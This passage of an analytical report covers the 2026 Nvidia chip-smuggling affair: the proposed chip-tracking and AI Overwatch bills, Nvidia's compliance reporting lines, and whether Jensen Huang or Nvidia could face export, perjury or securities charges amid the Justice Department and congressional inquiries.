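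Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill text under discussion in November offered a similar choice between inspections, company attestations and location signals. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on what the department accepts. If a site audit is enough, Nvidia could argue that it was already meeting the law's requirements at Megaspeed.

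The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes this. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical side with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster is promoting his own bill, so his recollection alone would not settle the question. But Nvidia has since decided to impose a location check on a whole class of customers, so it is hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible. The association's doubts would be more persuasive as an objection to requiring tamper-proof hardware in every chip.

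The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features could create new security weaknesses in American chips and in the systems that depend on them, including those of allied countries. Any feature that lets an outsider communicate with a chip carries this risk, which would be greatest if the feature could also send the chip commands. A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker much less to exploit. The drafts also allow physical inspections, which require no change to the chip.

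Supporters reply that the technology is already familiar. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its true location. This fairly describes the known cases, though GeoComply has a commercial interest in location checks.

The burden is mostly time and staff. Rudometkin said the November licensing rules were already putting honest, fully screened customers in Malaysia through "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". Reliable location checks might eventually reduce that burden, because BIS would have less reason to treat every buyer in Malaysia as a risk if it could see that the chips had stayed there.

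### The AI Overwatch Act

Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act deals mainly with lawful sales. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that it would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The bill also addresses remote access, in language backed by Senator McCormick. Feith (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that the bill would speed up exports to allies.

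By default, BIS already refuses licences to send Blackwells to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly take the decision away from the administration, which reversed itself on the H20 in three months and could do the same with Blackwell.

Banks got the bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last approval needed to attach both chip bills and a third bill, the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)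 cites Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support.

None of the three was law in early December. Faisal reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the annual defence bill and could publish the final text within days. Their prospects look good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But leaders can still remove provisions, as they did a year earlier with the Gain AI Act, a similar measure that Nvidia opposed with the White House's support.

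Warren supports all three bills. Huang's position is less clear. Banks told him at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. In a statement on 30 November, Nvidia said it trusted Congress to set limits on which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. This is a considerable change, since Nvidia had fought such limits, but the statement came in the same week as Huang's testimony and does not commit the company to any particular limit.

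Opponents argue that the bills would cost American companies sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urges Congress to leave the chip provisions out of the defence bill because they would harm the American industry. Huang has long made a similar argument.

Feith, a former Trump official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, answered this argument in June at the hearing that Huang had declined to attend. He said China's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls, and that China has also come to dominate industries the United States never restricted in this way, such as solar panels and batteries. He argued that market share in chips is the wrong measure, because selling China more chips helps Chinese firms build better models and cloud services, which compete with American ones around the world. He cited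 an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Feith has the stronger argument on Blackwells in the short term. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, so it would lose few expected sales under an 18-month ban. The longer-term effect on Chinese chipmakers is much harder to predict. But if Huawei is as far behind as Feith believes, a ban on lawful sales would leave Chinese buyers with a strong reason to pay smugglers. The AI Overwatch Act would therefore depend more on the Chip Security Act than having separate sponsors might suggest.

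### Who the compliance staff answer to

Better tracking would not have helped much if nobody at Nvidia acted on the results. On 17 November, while Huang was out of his job, Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee will hire outside experts and meet at least quarterly. Nvidia's existing trade compliance and national security teams were to report directly to the committee, and to Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, on daily operations.

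After Huang returned, Nvidia announced that its new chief compliance officer would report to him and the board. Nvidia had originally planned for the officer to report to a board committee (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). The chief security officer and the new vice president of global intelligence will also report to Huang. The vice president will lead a team that assesses the security risks of products, services and customers.

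There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a compliance officer with direct access to the chief executive can get a sale stopped quickly, and Huang can no longer leave the subject to Teter. But an officer who had found a problem with Megaspeed during Huang's affair would have needed to report it to someone else. The link to the board allows that, though its value will depend on whether the officer can block a sale without Huang's agreement. Quarterly meetings alone would be too slow, since Megaspeed placed more than half of its known orders within six weeks.

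## Did Huang or Nvidia break the law, and who is investigating?

Huang was describing what other people had done, so his admission is not a confession. Making a product that somebody else smuggles is not a crime. To accuse Nvidia of an export offence, the government would have to identify particular sales and show what the company knew when it made them. Huang's December 2026 statement is weak evidence of what Nvidia knew when Megaspeed was buying in 2024 and 2025. It may matter more for future sales, because Nvidia can hardly dismiss smuggling as a rumour the next time a customer looks suspicious.

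### What counts as knowledge

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, forbid anyone to sell, store, finance or service a controlled item "with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or will occur". *Part 764* of the regulations refers to this ban as General Prohibition Ten. The ban also covers companies that don't ship the goods abroad themselves. Nvidia could break it by selling chips to a server maker in California if it knew that the servers would go to China without a licence.

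Knowledge in these rules includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted this definition in 2004, when it proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard that would have made it easier to hold a seller responsible for what it ought to have noticed. The bureau never adopted the change, so a seller that misses a warning sign through carelessness does not have knowledge in this sense, though one that sees the sign and decides not to ask about it might.

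The high-probability test has been in the export rules since 1996, according to the law-school blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. American foreign-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988. Companies often pay bribes through agents, and the test stops them from escaping blame by not asking what an agent does with the money. Chips that pass through several resellers raise much the same problem.

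Huang's prepared denial is narrower than this definition because it covers only customers that Nvidia "believed" were diverting chips. The denial could therefore be true even if Nvidia had knowledge as the export rules define it.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as Nvidia's. In discussing BIS's charge that Amplifier Research acted with knowledge, Export Law Blog points out that the rules do not specify when a company, as opposed to an employee, knows something. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors say an Nvidia manager helped get the servers released. If his knowledge counted as the company's, Nvidia could be liable over those servers even if he had deceived everyone above him.

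### The penalties

The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. A sale worth $500 million could therefore bring a civil penalty of $1 billion.

A criminal case is harder to prove than a civil one. Under the U.S. Code, criminal penalties apply only to a person who acts "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing the conduct was unlawful. Civil penalties have no such requirement. If Nvidia ever faces a case of its own, it is much more likely to be civil.

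The government can also take away a company's right to export. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, lasting up to 180 days, without hearing from the company first. After a conviction for certain crimes, including smuggling and making false statements, the commerce secretary can deny export privileges for up to ten years. Nvidia sells all over the world, so losing its export rights would be far worse than a fine. It would also hurt so many American customers and investors that the government would probably avoid it.

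### Applying the test to Nvidia

Nvidia could have broken the law over Megaspeed in two ways. It could have known that Megaspeed was likely to send chips to China, or that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, in which case sales to it needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. The second possibility has had less attention, but the government could prove it without finding any smuggled servers.

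Nvidia can point to its compliance staff's finding that Megaspeed's parent was not Chinese. That is a good answer unless the staff had reason to think the ownership on paper was a front. Investigators would want to know whether the staff knew how recently Megaspeed had left a Chinese group and where its directors were based, and whether anyone asked who really controlled the firm.

On diversion, the important period begins in late 2024. By then Nvidia knew that officials were suspicious of Megaspeed's unopened boxes, and it kept supplying the server makers that sold to Megaspeed, including during the rush of orders in spring 2025.

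But reason to suspect diversion falls short of a high probability of it. Nvidia sent inspectors, which a company trying to avoid the facts usually wouldn't do, and they reported no diversion. Megaspeed's rental business could also innocently explain the size of its orders. Nvidia eventually stopped selling to the firm without the government requiring it to.

The evidence about the inspections could therefore help either side. If the inspectors reported that they could not open the crates and someone senior decided to continue sales anyway, the government could call that conscious disregard. If Nvidia stopped the sales as soon as it heard about the crates, as Teter says it did, that would show that its controls worked, though late. The inspectors' reports and the dates of the orders would matter more than what Huang told the Senate.

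To hold Huang personally liable, the government would need evidence of what he knew. He testified that Teter was responsible for compliance and checking customers. But Huang attended a meeting in 2025 about Singapore's investigation into Alice Huang, so he had at least one warning that did not come from the compliance department. It is unclear whether Megaspeed was still placing orders by then.

### Could he be prosecuted for his testimony?

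Two federal laws cover lying to Congress, each with a maximum of five years in prison. A witness commits perjury by making a false material statement under oath without believing it to be true. A statement is material if it could influence the inquiry. The false-statements law covers knowing and wilful falsehoods about material matters, whether or not they are made under oath. It applies to federal agencies as well as congressional investigations, so it also covers what Nvidia told officials about Megaspeed's inventory and what it wrote in its export licence applications.

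Huang testified under oath on both days, so either law could apply to what he told Congress. A case would be difficult to prove because he often testified about his beliefs or said he did not remember.

The leading case on evasive answers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. At a hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, when he had kept one in Geneva for years.

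A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that the perjury law does not cover a literally true answer, even one that doesn't respond to the question and is meant to mislead. If a witness evades a question, the questioner has to notice and ask again. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, a guide for prosecutors, explains that the jury must consider whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he was trying to mislead. Many courts apply similar reasoning to the false-statements law.

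When Warren asked about diversion in general, Huang defended only Megaspeed, an answer rather like Bronston's. Even if he meant to distract her, his answer would be perjury only if he did not believe it. The Senate's six-minute limit also helped him, because *Bronston* leaves it to the questioner to follow up and senators had little time to do so.

A witness who says "I believe" still commits perjury if he believes the opposite. The proof could be a message in which he told a colleague that Megaspeed was smuggling.

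Claimed failures of memory are harder still to prosecute, because the prosecution has to show that the witness did remember. In *United States v. Bronston*, the earlier appeal that he lost, Bronston also argued that nobody had proved he remembered his bank account when he testified. The court did not accept this, but it called the witness's belief a "crucial element" of the crime. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) describes Huang as largely evasive in the House interview and notes how often he repeated "I don't know". A jury might doubt that a chief executive had forgotten so much, but it would need evidence that he remembered a particular fact.

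Huang and Teter contradicted each other under oath about when Huang learned of the block on Megaspeed. That looks more promising for a prosecutor, but under a long-standing rule, one witness's word is not enough to prove ordinary perjury. Prosecutors would need a second witness or a document that supported Teter, and they would have to rule out an honest mistake about dates.

Huang testified that he had never had a defensive briefing about Alice Huang, Mollman reported. AsiaOne's *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the FBI had given Nvidia's leadership at least two defensive briefings on Chinese espionage tactics. Both accounts can be true if those briefings did not mention her or if he did not attend. The briefings make it more surprising that he told the House he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings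 about Chinese spying.

### What he told investors

Warren also accuses Huang of misleading Nvidia's shareholders. To bring a fraud case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would have to show that a statement was false or misleading and that it mattered to a reasonable investor. It would also have to show that Huang knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Shareholders suing for damages would also have to show that they relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out.

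Huang's 2025 denial is easier to challenge here than under the perjury law, because he did not need to be under oath, he stated it as a fact, and recklessness would be enough. Nvidia's December 2025 assurance that all of Megaspeed's chips were accounted for is open to the same challenge, given Teter's testimony about the inspections.

It would be harder to show that investors were misled and lost money as a result. Earlier newspaper reports of smuggling make Huang's denial look dishonest, but they would help him against shareholders, who could have read the same reports. Nvidia's shares fell sharply when he resigned, but investors were reacting to the loss of the chief executive and an alleged spy scandal as well as to any export violations.

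Nvidia has delayed filing its quarterly results with the SEC while it looks into whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led to any violation of US law, according to *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026). The delay means the company has not ruled out a violation, but it is not evidence of fraud.

### The American inquiries

Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are looking into Megaspeed under their own laws. In the United States, at least five bodies are examining parts of the affair:

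| Body | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, including the FBI | Smuggling by Megaspeed, people linked to Super Micro and others | Subpoenas to Nvidia; no charges against Nvidia or Huang |
| Commerce Department | Export violations | Megaspeed on the trade blacklist; no announced case against Nvidia |
| Senate Banking Committee | Nvidia's conduct and the government's enforcement | Commerce secretary due to testify on 17 December |
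| House Foreign Affairs Committee and House China committee | Nvidia's compliance and Huang's ties to Alice Huang | Huang's and Teter's interviews complete, with transcripts public |
| Nvidia's independent directors | Whether foreign intelligence targeted Huang | Unfinished |

### The Justice Department and the White House

Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), another Reuters story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness. Prosecutors want information about Megaspeed and about the diversion of Super Micro's products. Super Micro says Megaspeed has never been its customer. ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) confirmed the subpoena through its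 own sources on 2 December.

The next day, Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." He added that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records, CBS News reported. This may be true of Huang himself, but it would be very hard to believe of Nvidia, because the subpoena was in the news and Teter had testified about requests for records going back to 2024. If it is true of Huang, it suggests that investigators have not yet questioned him, even though senators most wanted to establish what he knew.

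Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has said repeatedly that he has no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia. Asked about this on ABC on 6 December, he said "absolutely not", according to *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said that the Justice Department had investigations "going into" Nvidia because of the firms it deals with. On CBS the same day, he denied that these were investigations into Nvidia. He seems to have meant that prosecutors are collecting evidence from Nvidia to charge others.

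Blanche also said that Nvidia was not a "target". Prosecutors use that word for someone they already have substantial evidence against and expect to charge, so his statement does not rule out later charges. He added that anyone at Nvidia who turned out to have committed a crime, including its chief executive, would be charged. President Trump had gone much further on 23 November, claiming that the department had "exonerated" Huang.

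Blanche's assurance is weak evidence that Huang is innocent because Blanche relied on existing inquiries into Super Micro and Megaspeed. Those inquiries had found no evidence that Huang knowingly transferred technology to China or acted as its agent, but three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that there was no formal investigation of Huang himself before Trump pushed for his return. US spy agencies had gathered information on Alice Huang but had nothing that would justify a counterintelligence investigation of Jensen Huang.

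These findings are still some evidence against a plan by Huang to supply smugglers, since such a plan might well have shown up in the documents and interviews Nvidia had given investigators. But investigators who were not examining Huang had less reason to look for evidence that he had ignored a warning. Steve Cash, a former CIA officer who heads an association of former national security officials, called the lack of a formal investigation "alarming, if unsurprising".

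### Cases that "died inside Commerce"

The Commerce Department would normally investigate export violations first. On the day of the hearing, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that this process had largely stopped working in 2025 and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI as their cases stalled. Dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped, according to an extract quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). The investigators blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and one former official said that "cases died inside Commerce."

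The report relies on insiders who may have grievances, and an investigation can stall for ordinary reasons, such as too few staff or uncooperative foreign governments. But the Justice Department announced several smuggling cases in late 2025 and 2026, which is consistent with the claim that agents were taking their work elsewhere.

One of Nvidia's better defences is that the government was also slow to act on Megaspeed. If the report is right, that defence is weaker, because senior officials may have been holding investigators back. The report would not show that Nvidia knew more than it admits, but it would help explain why nobody found out sooner.

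### What Congress is doing

Senators want to question Lutnick about this on 17 December. The Senate Banking Committee first arranged a sworn transcribed interview after Scott threatened to compel him to appear, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. Lutnick then promised on X to attend a public hearing. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said Lutnick had already gone back on his word once, and after Huang's testimony he moved to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick stayed away. The committee agreed by voice vote, which Lotz and Pantazi (2026) described as a precaution in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*.

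Scott can now issue the subpoena without another vote, according to *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Lutnick. Trump called the vote "somewhat insulting" but said, "Let them issue the subpoena." The committee has not subpoenaed Nvidia's directors, as Senator Ricketts wanted.

Scott's demand that Nvidia preserve its records may be more useful than another hearing, because much depends on what Huang's staff told him. Huang has testified that he routinely deletes messages. Deleting them to frustrate an investigation would be obstruction of justice, though routine deletion is not necessarily a crime. Prosecutors could charge obstruction without proving that Huang had lied or that anyone had smuggled a chip.

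The House inquiry has gone further into Huang's personal conduct. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he testified that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his phone and computer in China at least once, and that the devices held sensitive business information. He denied ever giving her confidential information, but she could have read it herself. Export controls apply to some technical data as well as to chips, so the contents of those devices matter. He also could not recall whether he currently holds a security clearance, or whether he had told the government about his affairs while he held one, which the committee says he was required to do.

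Teter told the House investigators, "I don't know what Jensen was thinking" when he took his own devices to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026) quotes both chairmen as saying there are "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic export compliance systems and a "clear need for further investigation". Blanche called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen" partly because it has a compliance programme, but having a programme does not show that it worked, which the chairmen doubt. Moolenaar has also called Huang's testimony "not credible".

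None of these committees can charge anyone. If Warren gets support for a criminal referral over Huang's testimony, it will go to the Justice Department, which does not have to act on it. The department's head has already vouched for Huang in public. Prosecutors usually have five years to charge a federal crime, so those serving under the next president could still bring a case about what Huang said in December 2026. A pardon would prevent that. Vice President Vance said on 25 November that he did not think Huang would need one, because Huang had not broken the law.
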